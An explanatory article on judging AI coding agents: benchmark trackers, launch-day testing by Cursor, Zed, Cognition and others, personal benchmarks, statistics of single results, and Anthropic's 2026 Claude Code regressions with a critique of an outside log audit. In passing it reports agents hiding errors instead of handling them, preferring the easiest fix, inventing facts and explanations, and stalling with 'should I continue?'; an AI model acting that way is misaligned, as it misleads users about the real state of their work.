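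In January 2026, the tracker showed a decline in Claude Code. Shihipar, posting on Hacker News as Thariq, replied that a fault had entered the harness on January 26 and that the team had removed it on January 28. He didn't say how much the fault had lowered performance. MarginLab's test runs 100 trials in two days, too few to detect anything but a large drop, so the fault may have caused only part of the decline or none of it.

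In the same discussion, a SWE-bench co-author objected that 50 tasks once a day were too few and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab's 50 runs would have cost $100 to $150 a day at Anthropic's usage prices, though it used a $200 monthly subscription instead. At those prices, the recommended 1,500 to 3,000 runs would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

The co-author also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation, and several people disagreed with treating it as noise. They argued that if Claude gives worse answers when the servers are busy, customers get those answers too, so a tracker should measure them. One commenter said a tracker should count a silent drop in quality but not an "overloaded" message, because a person who saw the message would just wait and try again. A test that runs once a day can't show whether quality depends on the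 time of day.

Brown runs a second tracker, described in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, and also sells access to competing models. The tracker plots each agent's daily pass rate like a share price, with a 90% margin of error. About one day in ten will fall outside that margin by chance, or nine or ten days per agent over the whole period, and the style of chart encourages people to see trends in those days.

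Besides the pass rate, MarginLab records tool calls, running time and tokens, which can give a first hint of a problem's cause. If the agent makes many more tool calls but solves fewer tasks, it may be floundering. If it takes longer but uses the same number of tokens, the servers may be slow.

However, a steady score doesn't refute users' complaints, because both trackers measure how an agent does on benchmark tasks in the tracker's own configuration. MarginLab's chart, for example, could have looked normal throughout the 100 days that a programmer's graphics processor sat idle.

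## Engineers' hard tasks at each model launch

On the day a new model comes out, makers of coding agents have no user complaints, no A/B test results and little or no usage data for it. They still have to decide whether to offer the model and how to set up the harness for it. They base these decisions on offline tests and on what their staff find when using the model, often on difficult problems the staff know well.

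### The weeks before a launch

Cursor gets early access to some models and spends weeks adapting its harness to them. Heule and Katz describe a loop:

1. Engineers start from the harness of the most similar model that Cursor already supports.
2. They run offline tests to find out where the new model gets confused.
3. Colleagues use the model and report problems.
4. Engineers adjust the harness and test again, until they are happy with the combination.

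Cursor writes separate prompts for different vendors and even for different versions of the same model. It finds that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude handles imprecise instructions better. A poor result in the first round may therefore be caused by the borrowed harness.

Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has less time because its users can connect any model. In WorkOS's *Zed's Anant Goel on evals, agent context, and the limits of git* (2026), Goel, an engineer at Zed, says a model could come out at 10:00 and someone would be using it in Zed at 10:01. The company tests every new model, mainly to check that Zed's tools and system prompts still produce the kind of behaviour users are used to. Goel considers a change of a couple of points in a score nearly meaningless, so the team reads complete transcripts, with some help from a language model,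 to judge whether a change in behaviour would disrupt somebody's work.

Some customers get a few days with a model before its release. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four companies used this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At Lovable, whose product builds apps from descriptions, some staff ran benchmarks while engineers did "vibe checks", building apps with the model to get a sense of its strengths and weaknesses.

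Cognition has its best developers use each new model for a real day of work, and asks whether they would keep the code. Silas Alberti, who leads its research, told Anthropic that "we trust no eval", because several models with excellent scores had failed as soon as engineers tried to use them. The company still pays attention to scores. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5 scored about 30%, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model. The team first suspected a bug, then found that its developers' experience matched the score.

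Anthropic uses a similar check for new Claude Code features, which must first become popular with staff. Wu told Willison that the company sets targets for active users and retention, and that unpolished features tend to miss those targets because colleagues stop using them. This check works less well for a new model, which engineers may keep using just because it is the newest.

### Why engineers bring their own tasks

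As with tests of instruction files, tasks that always give the same result can't distinguish two models, and these tasks accumulate in suites. Suppose both models always solve 60 of a suite's 100 tasks and never solve another 25. On the remaining 15, the old model succeeds 40% of the time and the new one 60%. The total score rises only from 66% to 69%, a difference too small for a suite of this size to detect reliably.

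DeepSWE is a public benchmark with about 100 tasks and four trials per task. Luu reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that the best models solve most of these tasks either every time or never. Their ranking therefore depends on a small group of tasks, and replacing a few of them could change the order.

Writing new tasks that models still fail takes a lot of time. For FrontierCode, Cognition spent about 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, or about three years of work for one person. Coding problems may stop distinguishing current systems within six months (AI Engineer, 2025).

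An engineer who has just watched an agent fail at a real problem has a task of about the right difficulty, with almost no extra work. The engineer can also judge how the agent reached its answer. During early access to Opus 4.6, a developer at bolt.new tried a chart bug that the previous model had failed to fix in more than five attempts. On its first try, the new model traced the bug to eight simultaneous searches of an outside service and to other requests that bypassed the code limiting how often the program may contact that service. Someone who knows the codebase can check this explanation in minutes. A working chart alone wouldn't have shown whether the agent had fixed the cause or hidden the symptom.

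### A moon landing in a flight simulator

One of Nate Schmidt's personal tests is a programmable space-flight simulator. In a one-line prompt, he tells the model to build a rocket and land it on the moon. According to Anthropic, Schmidt first let Claude Opus work on this for 12 to 16 hours, but it never landed the rocket. The rocket ran out of fuel in orbit, so the model added a lot more, which made the rocket too heavy to leave the atmosphere.

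A few weeks later, Schmidt gave Claude Fable 5 the same prompt. The first rocket reached a low orbit and came back down. The transcript showed that Fable had planned this as a test flight to collect measurements for the next mission, although it looked like another failure. Fable landed on the moon a few attempts later, after a couple of hours in total.

Fable's test flight makes it less likely that the landing was luck. Opus had been reacting to the last thing that went wrong, while Fable had a plan for the whole mission. But Anthropic's account describes only one run with each model, so readers can't tell how often each would think of a test flight.

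### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, has given the same project to successive Claude 4 models. The model has to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, for the language C. The compiler has to be good enough to build Linux. This task is useful for comparing models because they can get part of the way, as Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports:

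- The Opus models before 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler.
- Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real project.
- Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux for three types of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom.

For the last of these, 16 agents worked in parallel for two weeks without internet access. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

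Carlini also improved the tests and the harness during the project, so the results aren't due to the model alone. When the agents first tried to build Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then wrote a test that built most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's. If the resulting kernel failed, the agent could hand some of the files built by Claude's compiler back to GCC and try again until it found the faulty one. This let each agent work on a different bug. Carlini doesn't say how far Opus 4.5 would have got with this help, and finding out could cost another $20,000.

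The next model can improve on the remaining failures. On one type of processor, some of Linux's start-up code must fit into 32 kilobytes. Opus 4.6 could only produce code of more than 60 kilobytes, so its compiler uses GCC for that step. The programs the compiler builds are also less efficient than those GCC builds, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

Experts can judge qualities of the compiler that no test measures. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the new compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Carlini himself thinks the code is reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

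### A hiring test that Claude kept passing

Tristan Hume leads work at Anthropic on making software run faster, and designed a test for job applicants in this field. Applicants get a slow program for a simulated chip and have to make it finish in as few clock cycles as possible. More than 1,000 people have taken the test. Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how successive Claude models forced changes to it.

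By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by leaving the whole test to Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all applicants within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test there, with a two-hour limit. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 passed that version in under an hour and matched the best human result within two hours.

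Hume next tried a problem based on a difficult optimisation from real work, rearranging data in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 failed at first but solved it when Hume let it think for longer. Many engineers have struggled with this kind of problem, so the model had probably learned from their solutions. The third version consists of puzzles that use a tiny, very unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 did worse on these than Hume's colleagues, but the puzzles resemble the job much less.

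The second version is still a good test for models because it has no maximum score that they can all reach. Hume gives these results, where lower is better:

| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours in a harness for long runs | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ordinary Claude Code session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness for long runs | 1,579 |
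| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than 2 hours in that harness | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in that harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

The harness and working time matter about as much as the model. Opus 4.5 needed 24% fewer cycles when it had the improved harness and many hours than in an ordinary session. Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, beat Opus 4.5's two-hour result by working for much longer. An engineer who gave the old model an afternoon and the new one a weekend would learn little about how the models compare.

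### What one success is worth

Suppose the old model solves a hard task 5% of the time, and the new model either does no better or solves it 50% of the time. A success is ten times as likely if the new model is better (0.50 / 0.05), but a failure is only about twice as likely if it is no better (0.95 / 0.50). One success is therefore stronger evidence that the model has improved than one failure is that it hasn't.

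The engineer has to combine these figures with how likely such a large improvement seemed beforehand. If it had a 20% chance (odds of 1:4), a success raises that to 71% (10:4), and a failure lowers it to about 12%. If the engineer repeats the task after a success and the model fails twice, the evidence for "better" shrinks from 10:1 to 2.8:1.

Hard tasks are good for revealing a large improvement but poor for ruling one out. A success on a hard task is also stronger evidence of improvement than a success on a borderline task. If the old model solves a borderline task 40% of the time and a better model solves it 60% of the time, a success is only 1.5 times as likely with the better model.

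However, engineers seldom know that the old model's success rate is 5%; usually they have just seen it fail a few times. A model that solves a task 30% of the time still has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, and if that were the old model's rate, a success by the new model would favour "better" by only 1.7 to 1. A simple rule is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After five failures, as with the bug at bolt.new, this gives the old model an estimated success rate of one in seven, and the new model's success then favours "better" by 3.5 to 1.

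Picking tasks because the old model failed them creates another bias. Suppose an engineer tries 40 tasks, each of which the old model solves half the time, and keeps the 20 or so that it failed. A new model with the same ability will solve about ten of those. It will seem able to do half of what the old model couldn't, but the old model would also solve about ten on a second try. The engineer can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old model on the kept tasks alongside the new one.

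A model's success on one task is also evidence only about that kind of work. In Luu's small experiments, GPT-5.4 did better than the newer GPT-5.5 at making one program faster, but worse at writing a program that plays a board game. Programmers who had each tried a different one of these tasks could reasonably disagree about which model was better.

### Chosen examples

A success is much weaker evidence that a model has improved if people hear about it because it was a success. Suppose that 30 engineers each give the new model one task that the old one solves 5% of the time. Even if the new model is no better, there is a 79% chance that at least one engineer will see a success. If the new model solves such tasks half the time, at least one success is almost certain. Hearing that somebody had an amazing result is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the model is that much better than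 if it is no better.

The 30 results would be very strong evidence if the team counted all of them, because it should expect one or two successes from a model that is no better and about 15 from a better one. A maker can easily collect such counts by asking staff to write down each task before they try it and to report the result whether or not the model succeeds.

Published stories need the same caution. Anthropic chose which customers to feature in its articles about new models, and it had little reason to feature a failure, such as a simulator in which Fable 5 crashed every rocket. Carlini's account is more informative about the models' limits, since it covers several models on one task, including the ones that failed, and lists what the best one couldn't do.

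### Hope and changed prompts

People who have waited months for a new model want it to be good, and they can see which model they are using. Max Bittker, whose company builds training environments for AI models, told Luu that someone will typically be amazed by the new model, then discover that they were still using the old one. Luu compares choosing a model after one good result to a gambler wearing lucky socks.

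In one of Luu's experiments, the task was to speed up a program. When one model repeated the task in the same set-up, the speed of the resulting program varied with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. The averages of the best and worst GPT set-ups were only 6.9 points apart, so a single run of each could easily put them in the wrong order.

A blind comparison keeps an engineer's hopes for a new model from affecting the judgement. A colleague can run both models and give the engineer the two results in random order, without the models' names. When bolt.new tested Opus 4.6, its staff took a smaller precaution and agreed not to share their first impressions, so that one enthusiastic message wouldn't influence everyone else.

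The prompt can also change between the two attempts. An engineer who has seen why one model failed may unconsciously write a better description for the next. Even a small hint can matter a lot. When Opus 4.5 took Hume's test, it stopped after passing, concluding that the chip's memory speed ruled out further progress. Hume told it how few cycles were possible, but not how to get there, and it then found the trick. A later model that got this figure in its first prompt would have an unfair advantage.

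The simplest precaution is to save the exact prompt, the starting files and the time limit. To compare two models, the engineer should run both in the same harness. A maker such as Cursor that is deciding what to offer customers should instead run each model in the harness it has adapted to that model, because customers will get the two together.

### Tasks that leak into training

A personal task stops being a useful test if the model has learned the answer. Hume has published the old hiring test, and Carlini has published the compiler's source code, so later models may have been trained on both. A private task can also leak if the vendor trains on the user's conversations.

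In the best-known personal test, Willison has asked each new model since 2024 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he argued that a company that trained its model for this test would get caught, because the model would draw other animals on other vehicles much worse.

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) tried this systematically. Seven models drew eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and another model rated the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Some combinations are harder to draw than others, so Castillo also checked whether any company's model drew pelicans on bicycles better than its other drawings would predict. None did to a statistically significant degree.

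The result makes crude cheating unlikely. But the margins of error were about 0.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. It also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model on SVG drawings in general, because that would improve all 48 combinations together.

Engineers can check for memorisation by keeping a few variants of their coding tasks. If a model fixes a bug in the original project but fails after someone renames the functions and moves the bug to a different file, it may have memorised the fix.

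### The case for personal tests

The programmer Edward Yang recommends that everyone who codes with a language model keep a personal benchmark. ezyang, in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, argues that popular benchmarks cover only a small part of what people want from a model. The method has three steps:

1. When a leading model fails a task that it ought to manage, save the task.
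2. Turn whatever showed that the answer was wrong into an automatic check.
3. Run the collection on each new model, and after each change to the prompts.

In one of Yang's tasks, the model gets the source code of a program that turns terminal recordings into animated images and has to write a version that produces plain text instead. The first attempt divided the recording into frames differently from the original program. A more detailed prompt fixed this, but Yang kept the shorter one for the benchmark because a good model shouldn't need the extra help.

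For bad habits, such as hiding errors instead of handling them, Yang suggests saving only the transcript up to the point where the model went wrong. This works best for testing a new prompt with the same model. A different model would have taken other steps, so the saved transcript may put it in a situation it would never have reached on its own.

Yang took the idea from Carlini's earlier benchmark of nearly 100 tests, which came from Carlini's own conversations with models. Free tools now do much of the work of running such tests. Willison's *46 posts tagged “evals”* describes smevals, a tool from July 2026 that runs a small set of tasks with different models, prompts and harnesses and grades the results separately.

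### The case against them

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke doubts that quick tests reveal much. Strong models fail some trick questions for no clear reason, and models' drawings are hard to rank once they are all decent. Goedecke recommends giving a model real problems and working on them yourself at the same time. This takes a lot of time, because someone who hasn't worked on a problem can't tell whether the answer is good. GPT-5 disappointed many people at launch, but three months later a version of it was Goedecke's preferred coding model.

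Goedecke adds that people can't easily rank models that are better than they are. A weak chess player loses to every chess program released since the early 1980s, and might conclude that the programs stopped improving at that point.

This is a serious problem for impressions, but less so for tasks with a measurable result. The weak player can find out which of two programs is better by having them play each other. Likewise, Hume doesn't have to be better than Claude to count clock cycles, and anyone can see whether Linux starts.

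Real work can also fail to show the difference between two models. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), Willison describes spending two days restructuring a software library with a preview of that model, changing 39 files. When the preview ended with some jobs unfinished, Willison went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace, probably because both models could do most of the work.

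Goedecke and Yang are partly answering different questions. Hard tasks show whether a new model makes something possible that wasn't before, while months of ordinary work show whether a programmer is better off with it. Willison's experience suggests that a programmer can be hardly better off even when the model is more capable. A maker can learn a lot from hard tasks when deciding whether to offer a model at all, but before making an expensive model the default for everyone, it needs to know whether programmers are better off with it in ordinary work.

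Shortening a hard task so it runs faster can also change the result. In Luu's small test of writing a board-game program from one prompt, Claude Opus did substantially better than GPT. But when Luu tried to build a very strong player over many sessions, GPT seemed to do better, because Opus kept making up explanations for what it saw.

### Finding tasks that models still fail

Hard tasks have become difficult to find. Willison used to have a collection of them, but by November 2025 new models had solved them one by one. In February 2026, after the release of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, Willison again had trouble finding anything the new models could do that the old ones couldn't, and called Carlini's compiler the most convincing example so far. By July, Willison found it hard to name tasks that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could not do.

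The pelican benchmark, which asks a model to draw a pelican, has lost most of its value for comparing models. For about a year, better models drew better pelicans. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) reports that this is mostly no longer true. GLM-5.2 now draws better pelicans than Fable 5, which Willison considers the stronger model. The benchmark also doesn't test tool use or the ability to keep track of a long conversation. It is still a quick way to find out what a model costs to run. Kimi K3 used 13,241 reasoning tokens before drawing its pelican, which cost 25 cents.

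Engineers who look can still find tasks that models fail. Huryn (2026) put 105 bugs into two real codebases, mostly by undoing past fixes. The projects' own tests still pass, so nothing points to the bugs. In October 2026, after 43 models had tried, Huryn listed 29 of the bugs as "survivors". Wu told Willison that Claude's user interface designs still lacked taste. Spacing might be off, for example, even when everything worked as the prompt described. A task like that has no automatic check, so Goedecke's warning about impressions applies.

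Longer tasks are another way to find a model's limits. Schmidt next wants to see how long Fable 5 can look after a server system unattended, in runs lasting days to weeks. But long tasks are expensive to repeat. At the price of the Opus 4.6 run, running Carlini's project three times with each of two models would cost about $120,000. Most engineers will therefore have only one result per model, and the odds above are the best they can get with that.

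Engineers can learn more from each run by recording how much help the model needed. Luu has asked several models to develop a strong player for the board game Azul. All of them failed on their own in the same ways, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no difference between them. But after 15 to 20 corrections, Fable 5 could continue by itself, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.

Willison would like the companies to publish, with each new model, a prompt that its predecessor failed and the new one can handle. The companies would choose these examples, but anyone could run them on both models as often as necessary and change the details. Willison's *360 posts tagged “anthropic”* notes that Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 in November 2026 featured two open problems in black hole physics that the model had solved. These are hard tasks, but few programmers could judge how the model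 solved them.

### How staff differ from customers

The people who try a model before launch are unusual users. According to Wu, almost everyone at Anthropic uses Claude Code in auto mode and had it about two months before the public. Many new customers prefer to approve each edit, and Claude Code keeps its file-editing tool largely to show them each proposed change. Wu thinks people in auto mode could do without the tool. If the team had judged the tool only by what colleagues needed, they might have removed something new customers like.

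Anthropic's codebase is unusual too. In September 2026 the company merged more than 30,000 changes on some days, and the history of its main codebase takes up almost 100 gigabytes. An agent that searches this codebase well has passed a hard test, but the test doesn't cover work on a small shop's website with no automated tests and nobody to explain the code. Anthropic's staff can ask the person who wrote a feature how it works, and can run experiments that cost more than most customers would pay.

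These differences also affect the retention rule. Suppose half of all heavy users keep using feature A but only 5% of beginners do, and feature B has the opposite pattern. If 95% of staff are heavy users, 48% of staff would keep using A and 7% would keep using B. If only 20% of customers are heavy users, 14% of customers would keep using A and 41% would keep using B. The team would release A and drop B, although nearly three times as many customers would have kept using B.

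Early access for customers corrects some of this, but the companies that get it also have expert engineers. The maker could also recruit a few beginners, or have staff sign up again from scratch, as Embiricos recommends for Codex. Above all, staff need to run the same version of the product as customers, which some at Anthropic were not doing in 2026.

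## Faults that tests missed: Claude in 2025 and 2026

For much of March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. On April 23, Anthropic published a report that traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort level | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
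| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. An earlier report, from September 2025, describes three faults in the servers that run the models.

### A lower default effort level

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default effort level to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default on March 4. A dialog box in Claude Code explained the change.

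Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added startup messages and a selector to make the setting easier to notice, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7, the company made high the default again.

The tests had detected this loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much its customers would mind. A small average loss can be a large one for people who do difficult work. For example, if medium effort lowers the success rate on the hardest 10% of tasks from 60% to 40% and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 2 points, but someone who works only on those hard tasks sees their failure rate rise from 40% to 60%.

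The dialog box also didn't reach everyone. On Hacker News, richardjennings reported learning of the change only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and losing perhaps a day's work. In the same discussion, Cherny defended the new default as a good balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users.

### Reasoning deleted after an idle hour

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model later. Anthropic's servers also store the processed conversation for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. After an idle hour, the stored copy is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. In a Hacker News thread posted by mfiguiere, Cherny gave the extreme case of a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation.

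On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to make such returns cheaper. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then carry on as before. A bug made it do this instead:

1. The user returns after more than an hour. Claude Code tells the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning, as intended.
2. That instruction stays on, so every later request in the session deletes reasoning again.
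3. If the user sends a message while the agent is using a tool, a new turn begins, and even the reasoning behind the current job disappears.
4. Each deletion changes the conversation, so the stored copy no longer matches and the servers have to process the text again.

The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of why it was doing things. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the repeated processing also explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's analysis of the episode, notes that storing text for an hour costs twice the normal input price and 20 times as much as reusing stored text.

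Part of the drain may have had another cause. Sean Swanson analysed 119,866 requests and found that on March 6, Claude Code began storing most text for five minutes instead of an hour. Anthropic's Jarred Sumner confirmed that the change was intentional. *Thinking Depth Regression* later attributed Swanson's measurements to the deletion bug, but the change began 20 days before that bug shipped.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and dogfooding. An ordinary trial in a core suite would not have caught it, because the agent never sits idle for an hour. A test that simulated the idle hour would have had to check the second request afterwards as well as the first, because Claude Code was supposed to delete reasoning on the first.

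Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and involved how its servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

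Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant codebases, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the engineers already knew which changes to check, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false warnings the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. One user in mfiguiere's thread objected that they often leave a session for hours or days and expect to resume it with everything intact. Even the intended single deletion would have been a loss for that user.

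### A limit on the length of answers

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. A few weeks before Opus 4.7 launched, engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic shipped the line with the model on April 16.

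While investigating the complaints, engineers ran more ablations of the prompt with a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. It says the line worsened results in combination with other prompt changes.

The report doesn't give the number of tasks or the number of other tests that showed no drop, so the 3% drop could be due to chance. Chance is less likely because the drop was the same in two models, and removing one line has little downside, so Anthropic was right to act quickly. But 3% is only a rough estimate of the harm, from the one test that showed any.

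*Thinking Depth Regression* counts this as a fault that Anthropic caught before users noticed. Nobody outside the company had identified the line, but Anthropic found it in an investigation prompted by users' complaints.

### Why the faults looked like a general decline

A user who keeps the default settings and finishes every job in one sitting would see Claude Code get worse on March 4 and recover on April 7. A user who always uses high effort but leaves sessions open overnight would have trouble only between March 26 and April 10, and only after breaks. If the two compared their experiences, they would find different dates, settings and symptoms. Raising the effort level would help the first user but not the second.

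This matches InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), which says users' symptoms depended on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Anthropic says it was eventually able to find and fix them because users sent reports with the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

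Only the first two faults overlapped, for 12 days. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the faults was present between April 10 and April 16, but complaints continued. Some users may not have installed the fix, and some may have been describing earlier weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on April 16 that Anthropic acknowledged lowering the default effort but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. The full explanation of the deletion bug came a week later.

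By then, Anthropic had lost some goodwill. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

### An independent audit of 6,852 sessions

On April 2, three weeks before Anthropic's report, Stella Laurenzo published the most detailed outside evidence. She is a senior director at the chip company AMD, where she leads compiler engineers. Her GitHub complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026).

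The data came from the session logs of her collaborator Ben Vanik, and Claude Opus 4.6 analysed them and wrote the text. Vanik's copy, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), covers 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. It reports these changes, among others:

| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
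| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit also estimated how much the model had been reasoning. From March 12, the logs no longer contained the reasoning, but each reasoning block still had a signature. In 7,146 earlier blocks that had both, the signature had a 0.97 correlation with the length of the reasoning. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February and about 600 in March.

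Counts of reads and edits don't depend on anyone's mood, which makes them better evidence than most complaints. But the audit has several weaknesses:

- **The work changed.** Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and then expanded to ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the third. Reads per edit also fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks, so the largest drop came within the period that the audit treats as good.
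- **The count of bad phrases has no clear baseline.** Vanik wrote a hook that catches phrases such as "should I continue?" and makes the agent go on working. The audit says it fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but Vanik may simply not have written it earlier. The total is also unreliable, since the audit's breakdown by category adds up to 149 and its breakdown by day to 176.
- **The cost comparison is probably wrong.** The audit estimates that usage worth $345 in February rose to $42,121 in March, with 80 times as many requests for about the same number of prompts. It attributes part of the rise to the extra sessions. But February's figures show 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, and every prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February logs are almost certainly incomplete.
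- **The time-of-day analysis contradicts itself.** It calls 5 p.m. Pacific time the worst hour, although its own table shows less reasoning at 7 p.m. and 9 p.m.

The logs also come from one developer with an unusual set-up, which included more than 50 agents running at once and an instruction file of over 5,000 words. They are good evidence that the agent behaved differently on this work in March than in early February, but weaker evidence of how much Anthropic's changes contributed to the difference.

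### Where the audit and Anthropic's account differ

Both accounts describe an agent that reasoned less in March. The rate of interruptions roughly doubled again after March 24, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, which fits with the deletion bug appearing on March 26. The audit ended before the length limits were introduced.

The audit blamed a change that hid the model's reasoning from users, which Anthropic introduced between March 5 and March 12. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting a day before it began hiding the reasoning, so the audit's dates can't show which change was responsible. The lower effort setting is the more plausible cause, because it is meant to make the model reason less.

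Anthropic's account explains the February decline less well. The audit found that the decline began in the middle of that month, but the earliest fault in Anthropic's report dates from March 4. Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, a mode introduced with Opus 4.6 on February 9, in which the model determines how long to reason. Anthropic had considered the mode an improvement.

Cherny then examined sessions from a user who already had effort set to high. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, he found that the model had invented facts on turns with "zero reasoning emitted" and was correct on turns with deep reasoning. He said Anthropic was investigating, but the April report doesn't mention the problem. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the deletion bug might explain it. But that bug removed earlier reasoning from the conversation, while Cherny described turns on which the model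 produced no reasoning.

Laurenzo said that no combination of effort settings had stopped the agent from preferring the easiest fix. Vanik reported the same problem with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. If they are right, neither the effort setting nor adaptive thinking explains their problems before March 26. Vanik suspected that Anthropic was giving subscribers less reasoning when its servers were busy. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and the logs aren't enough to tell who is right. In the logs, the agent reasoned more during working hours than in the evening and at night, which doesn't fit a simple version of Vanik's theory.

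Nolan cites two other outside measurements. The security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan gives no sample size. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A 1-point difference between two models is not evidence that Claude Code got worse.

### Three server faults in 2025

The faults of August and September 2025 were in the systems that run the models, so they could affect people who never used Claude Code. Anthropic's report on them, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), describes three bugs.

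**Some requests went to the wrong servers.** From August 5, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a new version with a much larger input limit. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. On Amazon Bedrock the peak was 0.18%. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix took two more weeks to reach every platform.

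About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, the user's later messages tended to go there too. This concentrates the errors on fewer users, who each get a long run of bad answers. If the system had routed each message independently, with the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 100 messages would have had a 55% chance of at least one going to the wrong server.

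**Corrupted output.** On August 25, 2025, a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

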